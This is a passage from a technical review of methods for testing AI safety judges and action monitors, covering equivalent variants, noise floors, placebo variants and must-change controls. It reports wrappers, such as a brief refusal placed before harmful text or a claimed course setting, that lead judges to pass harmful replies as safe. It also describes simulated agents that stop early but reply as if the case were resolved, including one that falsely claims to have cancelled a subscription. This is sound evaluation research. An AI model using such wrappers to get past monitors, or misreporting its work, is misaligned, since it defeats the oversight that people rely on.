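Finally, Orion's variants are programs that the tester can run, and they are always grammatical because Orion deletes whole branches of the syntax tree. An edited transcript records events that never happened, and no comparable tool guarantees that it still makes sense. For example, if the agent's final reply is "I made three calls" and the tester inserts a fourth, the reply becomes false, and a judge could fairly object if the policy requires honesty.

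### How much evidence does each kind of variant have?

A claim that two transcripts are equivalent needs some warrant, and the available warrants differ greatly in strength. A plausible ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. The original text is still there, byte for byte. If the tester only adds something, such as the lookup of the opening hours, a program can confirm that every original character remains in its place. This guarantees only that nothing was lost. The tester still has to show that the addition triggers no clause.
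2. Code produced the new version, and a parser can turn it back into the original. For the refund written as a shell command, the parser must recover the same tool, order number and amount. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, checked their rewritten tool calls this way, and all 6,764 calls that they could convert passed. A tester can check a renamed order similarly, by reversing the substitution and comparing the result with the original.
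3. Both versions do the same thing in a simulated environment. This can reveal side effects that a parser would miss, but only if the simulation includes them and the tester compares the right moments.
4. Several people independently agree that the versions are equivalent, as Weng and colleagues required of three annotators for their rewritten policies. People can judge meaning, which the first three methods can't, but they may overlook one changed digit in a long transcript.
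5. An AI model says that the versions are equivalent. This is cheap, but the model may share the weaknesses of the judge under test. It may also approve a near miss, and then a judge that correctly changes its verdict will appear to be wrong.

The type of edit limits how a tester can show that a variant deserves the same verdict. Code can verify a renamed order, but no parser can confirm that a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning keeps its meaning, so people or an AI model must check it. A tester who wants thousands of variants should therefore start with edits that code can check.

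### A generator that comes with a proof

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, built a generator to test whether AI coding agents can still fix a bug when the surrounding code looks different but does the same thing. Their method tests agents rather than judges, but it shows the extent to which variants can be proved equivalent.

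Two code repositories C and C′ are observationally equivalent, written C ≡ C′, if on every possible input they return the same value or raise the same error, and have the same visible effects on the outside world. If one halts, the other must too. This is stronger than equivalence modulo inputs (EMI), which requires agreement only on chosen inputs. A transformation is semantics-preserving if applying it to any repository, anywhere it fits, gives an equivalent repository.

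The generator is a short program in a language called VDL, which picks transformations at random and applies them. Mahmud and colleagues prove that every repository C′ that a well-formed VDL program can produce from an original C has two properties:

- C′ has the same files and the same test files as C.
- C′ ≡ C.

The proof covers each part of the language in turn. Only one instruction, "rewrite", can change the repository. It changes the contents of ordinary source files but never the tests, which proves the first property. Each rewrite uses a semantics-preserving transformation, so the result is equivalent to what came before. Equivalence is transitive, so any sequence of rewrites ends in a repository equivalent to the original.

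The same argument would work for transcripts. If each edit leaves the facts in F_p unchanged, so does any sequence of edits, because equality is transitive too. A tester who can apply or leave out each of ten such edits could make 1,024 versions. But each edit has to preserve those facts in every transcript the tester might apply it to, including those that earlier edits have changed, and the policy has to stay the same throughout.

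The proof also assumes that each of the 14 transformations preserves semantics, which is the difficult part. One renames local variables, and several insert code that never runs. Even unused code can change what a program does, because some programs inspect their own structure. If a program lists all its variables, an extra one will show up in the list. The transformations apply only where the change can be shown to be safe. The renamer skips any variable whose name might matter elsewhere and avoids new names already in use. Renumbering an order in a transcript calls for the same precautions, since the new number might already belong to another order.

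To check the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one wherever it fitted in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before. They call this "evidence rather than proof", because the tests don't cover everything the code can do. A comparable check for transcripts would apply each edit to many of them and use a rule checker to confirm that the facts haven't changed.

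Eight agents, made by combining four models with two agent frameworks, then attempted 54 repair tasks. Each agent tried each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. Success rates were up to 6.7 percentage points lower on the variants, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of agent and benchmark.

They used 20 variants once each, instead of a few variants many times, because this gives the most precise average for the same number of runs. If N is the number of variants and K the number of runs on each, the variance of the average is

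σ²/N + ν/(N·K),

where σ² measures how much the variants differ in difficulty and ν measures the random variation between runs on the same variant. With the total N·K fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when K = 1. The same holds for a safety judge if the aim is to estimate its average rate of unsafe verdicts across a class. To show that one particular variant causes a flip, the tester still has to repeat it.

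Some agents noticed that the code had been altered, and a few undid all the changes before starting work. A judge might likewise find an edited transcript odd and treat the oddness as suspicious. Limiting edits to details that could plausibly occur in a real run, such as a different order number, reduces this risk.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a tool from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for AI judges automatically. It has a fixed set of recipes for single replies:

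- rewrite the reply so that the correct label changes;
- change only the layout, by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation;
- paraphrase the reply;
- make it longer or shorter without changing its content;
- submit the identical reply several times;
- for judges that give grades, write new replies that deserve each grade.

The changes to layout, wording and length are meant to produce equivalent variants, which should all receive the same verdict. The rewritten label is a control that should change the verdict, and the identical copies measure how much verdicts vary when the transcript stays the same. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the variants, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them.

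The harness can also edit the transcripts of agents. One language model reads the transcript and plans a series of edits, and another carries them out. A third keeps a summary of the changed conversation so that later edits stay coherent with earlier ones, and a fourth can check the result. The edits are meant to make the transcript violate or satisfy the judge's rubric, not to keep the verdict the same. This method could turn the refund transcript into the near miss, but it isn't designed to produce the four equivalent variants.

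Dev and colleagues tried this mode on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. They used 16 transcripts for each direction, with these results:

| Judge | Broken transcripts recognised (of 16) | Corrected transcripts recognised (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed more violations than the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised more false alarms. But each gap is due to three transcripts, too few to rank the models confidently. All four models are well behind the best ones of December 2026.

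Reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts that were meant to break the rubric, but in only 2 of the 16 that were meant to satisfy it. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the safety training of GPT-4o, which made the edits and apparently tended to avoid writing harmful behaviour. A newer model with similar training might have the same difficulty. Simple code may be a better way to make some of the controls whose verdict must change, because moving an existing eligibility check, for example, doesn't require a model to write anything harmful.

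For single replies, the reviewers accepted every variant without edits. The harness then measures how often the judge gives the expected label. This differs from a flip rate because a judge that gives the original and the variant the same wrong label fails the test, even though its verdict didn't change. On replies from HarmBench, the four judges averaged between 50% and 62% on the three layout changes and 72% on paraphrases. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, they averaged 73% to 83% on layout changes and 58% on paraphrases. Dev and colleagues selected only ten items from each benchmark, so these averages are rough. To find out how much of the error came from the layout, a tester would need to compare the judge's verdict on each variant with its verdict on the original.

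### SANE

A more basic weakness of a fixed list of recipes is that the same edit can be irrelevant to one judge and important to another. Ludwick and Hsiao try to fix this with SANE. Reformatting a summary shouldn't affect a judge that checks whether it is faithful to its source, but it may affect one that grades professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise a score for coverage. In the same way, which transcripts count as equivalent depends on the policy being applied.

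SANE starts from six general requirements for any judge. They include repeatability, robustness to irrelevant changes, and monotonicity, which means that a score should move in the right direction when the text gets better or worse. For each judge, an AI agent then does the following:

1. It reads the judge's instructions, its code and some typical inputs.
2. It works out what the judge must be able to do. A toxicity judge, for example, has to recognise insults that contain no swear words.
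3. It writes recipes that test these abilities. Each recipe describes a change and says how the score should respond.
4. It applies each recipe to real texts to produce test cases.

In one case, the agent took a neutral passage about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a politely worded comparison of the local association to a daycare. The toxicity score should not fall, apart from a small allowance ε for random variation:

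score(changed) ≥ score(original) − ε.

This is a metamorphic relation but not an equivalence, because the score may rise. Only some of SANE's recipes require the score to stay the same.

A test case counts as valid only if it passes three checks. The recipe must fit what the judge is supposed to measure (A). The new text must actually contain the change that the recipe describes (Z). And the expected relation must hold for this particular text (I). The share of valid cases is therefore

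Pr(A) × Pr(Z given A) × Pr(I given A and Z).

For SANE this is 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987, or about 57%. For the Judge Reliability Harness it is 0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986, or about 61%. SANE's recipes fitted the judges more often, but its agent was worse at carrying them out. With either tool, about four in ten potential cases were invalid, so a tester who skipped the checks would blame judges for many errors they hadn't made.

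The refund example can fail in each of these ways. A recipe that moves the eligibility check but keeps the same verdict is wrong under the policy. A recipe for renumbering the order may be sound, but the agent might miss an occurrence of the number. A recipe for inserting a lookup may usually work but fail on a transcript where the lookup returns a card number.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared the two tools on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the cases for both tools, and GPT-5.2 voted three times on each validity check. They tested ten cases for each suitable pairing of a recipe with a judge and kept the pairing if at least six were valid.

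| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Different recipes that fit a judge | 108 | 7 |
| Pairings of a recipe and a judge | 133 | 35 |
| Pairings where the recipe fits | 108 | 25 |
| Pairings with at least 6 of 10 valid cases | 77 | 21 |
| Of these, pairings that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Pairings with 10 of 10 valid cases | 22 | 14 |
| Of these, pairings that exposed a fault | 8 | 7 |
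| Rank correlation with human-labelled results | 0.852 | 0.100 |

Comparing 108 with 7 overstates SANE's advantage, because the harness uses the same seven recipes for every judge while SANE writes new ones each time. Counted as pairings, the numbers are 108 and 25. The gap also shrinks as the standard rises. At a standard of ten valid cases out of ten, SANE found faults with eight pairings and the harness with seven. SANE's clearest advantage is its range. It found faults in all five kinds of judge, while the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

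The rank correlation measures how well the tests distinguish good judges from bad ones. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how well they detected unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels, and then by how many generated tests they passed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. SANE's 0.852 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0015), whereas the harness's 0.100 is indistinguishable from no relation. SANE's result is encouraging because its tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as FaithBench without using human labels. But the result covers only faithfulness, and none of the five judges applied a safety policy to an agent's transcript.

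SANE also relies on the weakest warrant in the ranking. No person checked its cases, so nobody knows how often GPT-5.2 approved a bad one. Each judge scored each text only once, and one violated relation was enough to count a pairing as exposing a fault, so some of the 31 may reflect random variation that exceeded the allowance. For agent transcripts, a tester could reduce both problems by having a model like SANE's propose the edits, ordinary code make them, and a parser or rule checker confirm the result wherever the policy is specific enough.

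## When does a changed verdict count as an error?

When a tester runs a judge on equivalent variants of a transcript, some verdicts will probably change. The judge may have made an error, but the verdict might also have changed on a rerun of the original, the variant might not be equivalent, or the policy might leave the case open. The tester needs rules for deciding which changes count as errors, and statistics for estimating how many changes would happen by chance.

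### Verdicts that must stay and verdicts that must move

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an if-then statement about a system f and two inputs x and x′:

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′)).

A violation occurs when the inputs satisfy the required input relation (R_in) but the outputs don't satisfy the required output relation (R_out). In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for one wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

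*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced a checklist for testing language models. The checklist separates invariance tests, where the output must stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where the output must move in a known direction. In an invariance test, for example, replacing one city's name with another in a review shouldn't change whether a model rates the review as positive.

For a safety judge J, invariance means J(x) = J(x′), as with the renumbered refund order. A directional test could add a violation to the transcript, such as the customer-profile lookup from the same example. The variant can't be safer than the original, so a change from UNSAFE to SAFE is an error and every other outcome is allowed. The tester doesn't need to label the original, but a judge that always returns UNSAFE will pass the test.

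A must-change control, like the refund transcript with the late eligibility check, is stricter because the judge passes only if its verdict changes from SAFE to UNSAFE. But the tester has to know that the original is SAFE, a kind of label that metamorphic testing usually doesn't need.

### Conditions for a violation

A changed verdict on an invariance test counts as an error if the two versions of the transcript are equivalent, the change isn't due to random variation, and the policy determines the correct verdict.

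It is easy to mistake two variants for equivalent when they are not. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 metamorphic relations for ordinary language tasks. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. When the team checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors. If that sample was representative, roughly 7% of all the tests were false alarms, which is as large as many of the effects that researchers try to measure in safety judges.

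*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, attributes false alarms partly to edits that accidentally change the meaning, such as a misspelling or a loose paraphrase. False alarms also occur when two answers differ but are both acceptable. A judge that can only return SAFE or UNSAFE mostly avoids this second problem, but accidental changes of meaning affect it as much as any other model.

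Random variation is harder to dismiss for judges than for the models Cho and colleagues studied, for which they found it was not a major concern. A percentage point or two of noise matters little when the failure rate is 18%, but it can hide an effect of 2%. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that many studies run each test only once or a few times, and it calls for repeated runs and significance tests. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, doesn't remove this variation. At that setting, the five judges Weng and colleagues tested had noise floors between 0.7% and 6.8%.

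The correct verdict also has to be clear. If the policy leaves a case open, a flip shows that the judge is inconsistent, but neither verdict is a mistake. Weng and colleagues call an ASSEBench transcript clear if its strict and lenient human labels agree. *Style Over Substance* counts a flip only if the judge's original verdict matched the benchmark's label, so each counted flip should be a new error. One of the researchers checked 100 flips by hand and confirmed 90 as errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabelled replies as refusals although they contained usable harmful content. About half of the 100 flips came from a simple keyword matcher rather than an AI judge.

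A flip counts as an error only if it meets all three conditions. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of the flips by GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model they tested, as unreasonable because the transcripts were clear and the policies equivalent. But this judge flipped no more often on the rewritten policies than on identical reruns, so many of its unreasonable flips, perhaps all, may be random variation.

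### How many flips does chance produce?

Suppose a judge returns UNSAFE with probability p on the original transcript and q on the variant, and the runs are independent. The verdict can flip from UNSAFE to SAFE, with probability p(1 − q), or from SAFE to UNSAFE, with probability (1 − p)q. Adding these gives

flip rate = p + q − 2pq.

If the variant is an exact copy of the original, then q = p, and the same formula gives the noise floor:

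noise floor = 2p(1 − p).

The excess flip rate is the difference between the two:

excess = (p + q − 2pq) − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose two judges read a large set of harmless transcripts and an equivalent variant of each:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAFE on the original (p) | 5% | 1% |
| UNSAFE on the variant (q) | 5% | 7% |
| Raw flip rate | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Noise floor | 9.5% | 2.0% |
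| Excess flip rate | 0% | 5.9% |

Judge A has the higher raw flip rate, but the variant has no effect on its verdicts. Judge B flips less often, but the variant raises its false-positive rate from 1% to 7%. A tester who compared only the raw flip rates would wrongly conclude that Judge A is more sensitive to the variant.

Something similar happens in Weng and colleagues' results. GPT-5.4-mini's raw flip rate on equivalent policies was about 7.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 4.3%. Subtracting their noise floors of 6.8% and 0.7% reverses the order, leaving an excess of 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That doesn't make GPT-5.4-mini the better judge overall, because its verdicts change more often when the same input is rerun.

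### What the excess flip rate misses

The excess flip rate misses any change the variant causes when p is 0.5, because the factor 1 − 2p in the formula is then zero. An edit could make a judge that returns UNSAFE half the time return it every time, and the excess flip rate would still be zero.

The excess can also be negative. If p is 0.8 and q is 1, the flip rate is 20% and the noise floor is 32%, so the excess is −12 points. The variant had a real effect, but it made the judge more consistent by raising the rate of its more common verdict from 80% to 100%.

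Positive and negative excesses can cancel when averaged over many transcripts. Suppose a variant raises the probability of UNSAFE from p = 0.1 to q = 0.2 on half of the transcripts and from p = 0.9 to q = 1 on the other half. The excess is +8 points on the first half and −8 on the second, so the average is zero, although the judge is ten points stricter on the variant of every transcript. If the budget allows, it is better to run the judge several times on both versions and compare q with p directly.

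Weng and colleagues report some negative values for the excess. For GPT-5.4-mini on the R-Judge transcripts, it was −2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.0% to −0.7%). They attribute this to more random variation on R-Judge's short, formulaic transcripts. But random variation alone should give an excess of zero, because it affects the variant and the reruns equally.

A likelier cause is their reference verdict, which is the majority verdict from three reruns. A majority is more stable than a single run, so a variant disagrees with it less often than two single runs disagree with each other. If flips are counted against the majority and the variant has no effect, the expected excess is

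−p(1 − p)(2p − 1)².

With p = 0.9, this is −5.8 points. The bias can reach half the noise floor, or about 3.4 points for a judge with GPT-5.4-mini's noise floor of 6.8%. A bias that large would be enough to explain the −2.9%. The bias would also make the positive excesses in the study somewhat too low, especially for the noisier judges. A tester can avoid it by comparing the variant with each single rerun and averaging the results.

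### Noise floors that can't be compared

Weng and colleagues run a judge three times on the same input and report the share of pairs of runs that differ. *Style Over Substance* also uses three runs but reports the share of replies on which the three verdicts are not all the same. The probability of that is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

which is 1.5 times the 2p(1 − p) for a pair. The ratio is exact in any set of results. When three SAFE-or-UNSAFE verdicts are not unanimous they must split two to one, so exactly two of the three pairs differ. A noise floor of 3% in *Style Over Substance* is equivalent to 2% in Weng and colleagues' study.

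*Style Over Substance* treats all of DeepSeek-Chat's flips as indistinguishable from noise, because the model's highest flip rate, 3.5%, is below its noise floor of 4.8%. But the flip rate counts only changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one. For a judge that is usually right, chance produces such changes at about half the rate at which two reruns differ, or about a third of the published noise floor. For DeepSeek-Chat that is roughly 1.7%, half the highest flip rate. The evidence for a real effect is still weak, because it rests on about ten replies, but the noise floor isn't a good reason to rule one out.

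### Placebo variants

Rerunning the identical transcript measures only the randomness in a judge's verdicts. A placebo variant shows how the judge reacts to trivial changes in general, because it changes something that nobody would expect to matter. If the verdict flips as often on the placebo as on the variant under study, the tester can't attribute the flips to the particular change in that variant.

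Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested action monitors with two placebos, one of which adds a space to the end of the agent's action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, the extra space changed no verdicts by Gemini 3.8 Flash but 4.1% of those by Llama 4 Maverick. It also changed 3.4% of the verdicts by Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model they ran on their own hardware and set to always pick the most likely next word. A model run this way should give nearly identical answers to identical input, so a noise floor measured only from reruns might have been close to zero.

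The other placebo adds a Python tool to the list of tools that the monitor sees but leaves the tool call unchanged. They needed this placebo because rewriting a call as Python code also required adding the tool. Adding the tool alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.2. Without the placebo, a reader would have credited that rise to the Python code. They therefore subtract the placebo's flip rate from that of the code variants.

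A placebo flip is still an inconsistency, and a company choosing a monitor might well care that a stray space can change the monitor's decisions. Testers subtract placebo flips only to isolate the effect of the change they want to study.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

Even with a good baseline, a small excess can arise by chance. A tester needs about 185 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 percentage points over a 5% noise floor, and about 477 for an excess of 3 points, according to Weng and colleagues' formula.

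These numbers refer to transcripts, and making more variants of each one is a poor substitute for adding transcripts. If a transcript is borderline for a judge, the verdicts on several of its variants may flip together. Suppose a tester makes ten variants of each of 100 transcripts and finds that the verdict flips in 5% of the 1,000 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If all ten variants of a transcript always flipped together, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 4.3 points.

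The usual remedy is to bootstrap by transcript. The tester draws transcripts at random from the set, each with all its variants and allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the old one. The tester then recalculates the flip rate, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Weng and colleagues did this 10,000 times. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also resampled whole transcripts, because their data contain several steps from the same run.

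McNemar's test checks whether verdicts changed more often in one direction than the other. It uses only the verdicts that changed. If the variant has no effect, a change in either direction is equally likely. In *Style Over Substance*, putting a disclaimer in front of harmful replies moved ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts from SAFE to UNSAFE and none the other way. If the disclaimer had no effect, the probability of a split that lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The paper's flip rate for this case is 0% because it counts only new errors, and all ten changes corrected errors.

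McNemar's test doesn't need a noise floor, because random flips should balance out. But it can miss flips caused by the variant, since those can balance out too. If a variant makes a judge stricter on 30 transcripts and more lenient on 30 others, the test detects no effect, although 60 verdicts changed. A flip rate above the noise floor can reveal the effect, provided the judge wasn't already undecided about those transcripts.

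The two approaches can give different results, as they did for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put a sentence about ethical reflection before harmful replies, 14 verdicts changed to SAFE and five to UNSAFE. McNemar's test gives p = 0.064, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers then compared these flips with disagreements between reruns of the same replies. Fourteen replies flipped only with the sentence and none varied only on reruns, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

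Testing many variants also produces false alarms. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 37%. *Style Over Substance* corrects for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of nine p-values by nine, the next by eight, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. For Llama Guard 4, the ethical sentence moved ten verdicts to SAFE and one to UNSAFE (p = 0.012). This was the fourth smallest of the judge's nine p-values, so the correction multiplies it by six, giving 0.070, which is no longer significant. The paper corrects within each judge but not across all eight judges, so an isolated significant result still calls for some caution.

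### Why stable verdicts are not enough

None of these statistics can show that a judge is any good if all the variants are equivalent. A judge that gives every transcript the same verdict never flips. A judge that decides by coin toss changes its verdict half the time, but its noise floor is also 50%, so its excess flip rate is zero.

Must-change controls expose both. The tester calculates the share of altered transcripts that the judge marks UNSAFE and subtracts the share of their SAFE originals that it marks UNSAFE. This paired difference estimates the average of q − p:

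| | Excess flip rate on equivalent variants | Paired difference on must-change controls |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0 | +1 |
| Always returns UNSAFE | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

Weng and colleagues include a control of this general kind by switching from a strict policy to a lenient one. The most thorough example that changes the transcript instead is a set of 400 test cases in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026).

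### Faults paired with clean runs

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk with rules much like those for the refund agent described earlier. Its agent must also identify the customer, read the refund policy for the item, refund exactly the authorised amount, and tell the customer only what the records support. If no refund is due, it must pass the case to a human.

A fixed script produces the clean runs by following this procedure perfectly. Another program makes a single edit to a clean run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the tool calls so that their results match the edited run. The correct label of every transcript is therefore known without human labelling. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 examples of each of six faults. Of the faulty runs, 251 were made from a clean run that is also in the set.

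Mohammadi tested four judges based on small open models and a program with eight fixed rules. Three of the judges used Qwen2.5 14B. One received only the request and the final reply, one checked every step, and one took the majority vote of three such step-by-step checks. The fourth judge used Llama 3.1 8B to check every step.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
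| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | +0.602 |
| 14B, reply only | 61.3% | 33% | +0.163 |
| 14B, every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.829 |
| 14B, every step, three votes | 84.3% | 1% | +0.813 |
| 8B, every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.012 |

The 8B judge flagged all 100 clean runs, and its paired difference is about zero, although it has the highest recall of the five judges. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was still a respectable 0.852 because three quarters of the test set is faulty. The judge did name the right step in 222 of its 297 correct alarms, so it seems to have picked up some information about the faults that never affected whether it raised an alarm. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so the prompt may partly explain these results.

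The reply-only judge shows a less obvious problem. Four of the six faults leave the final reply exactly as it was, so this judge received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one. It couldn't possibly detect these faults, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76%:

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply only: recall (paired difference) | Every step, 14B: recall (paired difference) |
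|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | no | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Skips the eligibility check | no | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before finishing | yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

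The judge's recall on the first four rows comes from false alarms. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly refused because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where a refund is due, which is where the judge raised most of its false alarms. When Mohammadi reran the same model on a newer version of the software that serves it, recall on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, but the paired difference was still zero.

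The 14B judge that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms. This result was partly due to its instructions. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, the paired difference on those faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69.

Despite its overall +0.829, the judge missed most of the invented promises, which used four fixed sentences. It caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. In one run the agent falsely told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", and the judge went through all the steps and approved the run. Taking three votes didn't help much, because on most of these misses all three votes were wrong.

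A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs could still have a false-positive rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

Injected faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk for 60 cases, and the fixed rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught six of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the same series of runs. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case, which is a kind of early stop that the fault-injection program never produces.

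## How often do graders of single replies and refusals change their verdict when only the wrapping changes?

Equivalent variants are easier to build for a single reply than for an agent's transcript. The tester can leave the reply unchanged and add a fixed piece of text before or after it, which is the easiest kind of edit to check with code.

### Nine wrappers around 600 replies

*Style Over Substance* tests eight judges by adding text to replies without changing the replies themselves. The researchers took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. They wrote nine fixed pieces of text, called wrappers. Six make a harmful reply sound responsible, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. Applying each wrapper to every reply of its type produced 2,700 wrapped replies, and a byte-by-byte check confirmed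 that each one still contained the original.

Five of the wrappers change only the tone, for example by adding a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics or a closing lecture. The other four also add a claim. For example, one presents the material as part of a university course, and another puts a brief refusal before the harmful text.

The table shows how often a wrapper turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, next to each judge's published noise floor. The noise floor for Llama Guard 4 comes from wrapped replies.

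| Judge | Brief refusal added | Course claimed | Highest for any tone-only wrapper | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

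GPT-4o-mini reversed 58 of its 291 correct UNSAFE verdicts when a brief refusal was added before the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed one verdict with the same wrapper. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts, or about three replies, for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that OpenAI built to apply written policies.

Most judges were steady under most wrappers, and each large failure was specific to one judge and one wrapper. A tester who tried only one wrapper could rank GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 either way, because GPT-4o-mini looks more than twice as fragile with the brief refusal, while Llama Guard 4 looks twelve times as fragile with the course. The result also depends on the judge's instructions, since a stricter grading prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

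The flip rate also varied by reply. The brief refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful replies written by Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but on only 8% of those written by GPT-4. It flipped the verdict on 13 of 28 replies containing disinformation and on none of the 17 about malware or hacking. A judge with this weakness would understate harm more for some models than for others. The researchers could not show that wrappers changed the safety ranking of the four models that wrote the replies, because the ranking was already unstable without wrappers.

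The general-purpose judges here are their developers' small or mid-sized models, and the replies come from models several generations old. About 60% of the replies also break off mid-sentence. The exact rates may therefore not apply to the strongest judges of December 2026.

### Does an added claim change the message?

Pooled across all tone-only wrappers, GPT-4o-mini flipped 2.1% of its correct verdicts and Llama Guard 4 flipped 1.7%. No other AI judge flipped more than 0.6%. Wrappers that add a claim flipped 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's, so most of the effect comes from additions that a critic could say change more than style.

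The critic has a point, because opening a reply with a refusal adds a claim that was not in the original. Presenting the reply as course material puts the same text in a setting where it might be acceptable. If the policy makes an exception for such settings, the two versions are not equivalent, and a changed verdict need not be an error.

GPT-4o-mini, however, had instructions to grade content and not tone, and to treat a reply that begins by refusing and then supplies the operational detail as unsafe. It flipped its verdict on exactly this kind of reply.

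The argument is slightly weaker for Llama Guard 4, because the researchers ran it with its built-in format and without that instruction. But only the reply mentions a course, so the judge has no evidence for the claim outside the output it is checking. If a policy accepted such claims, any model's harmful output could be excused by adding one.

Human checks support the same conclusion. Two annotators looked at 145 items and found the underlying content unchanged in all of them. The sample included 44 flips in which a harmful reply had passed as safe, and all 44 were errors. The evidence is not fully independent, since one annotator was an author of the paper and the other saw only 40 items. One wrapper remains doubtful because it mentions dangerous topics before a refusal, and the user may never have raised them.

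### Rerunning the judge doesn't help

Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate with the brief refusal only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The wrapper did make the judge less certain, as its three verdicts differed on 10.0% of the replies, up from 0.5% without a wrapper. But 14.4% of the replies flipped on every run, so a majority vote could not correct them.

Llama Guard 4's verdicts hardly varied between runs. With the course wrapper, 11.9% of its correct verdicts flipped on all three runs, compared with 12.3% on a single run.

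Taking the majority verdict of repeated runs makes an error less frequent if it occurs in under half of the runs, but more frequent if it occurs in over half. If a wrapper lowers a judge's chance of returning UNSAFE on a harmful reply to 10%, the majority of three independent runs will be UNSAFE less than 3% of the time.

### What counts as a refusal?

*Style Over Substance* includes the simplest kind of refusal classifier, a list of phrases such as "I cannot", as a baseline. When the researchers put a sentence announcing the requested information in front of 287 refusals that this classifier had handled correctly, it marked all of them unsafe.

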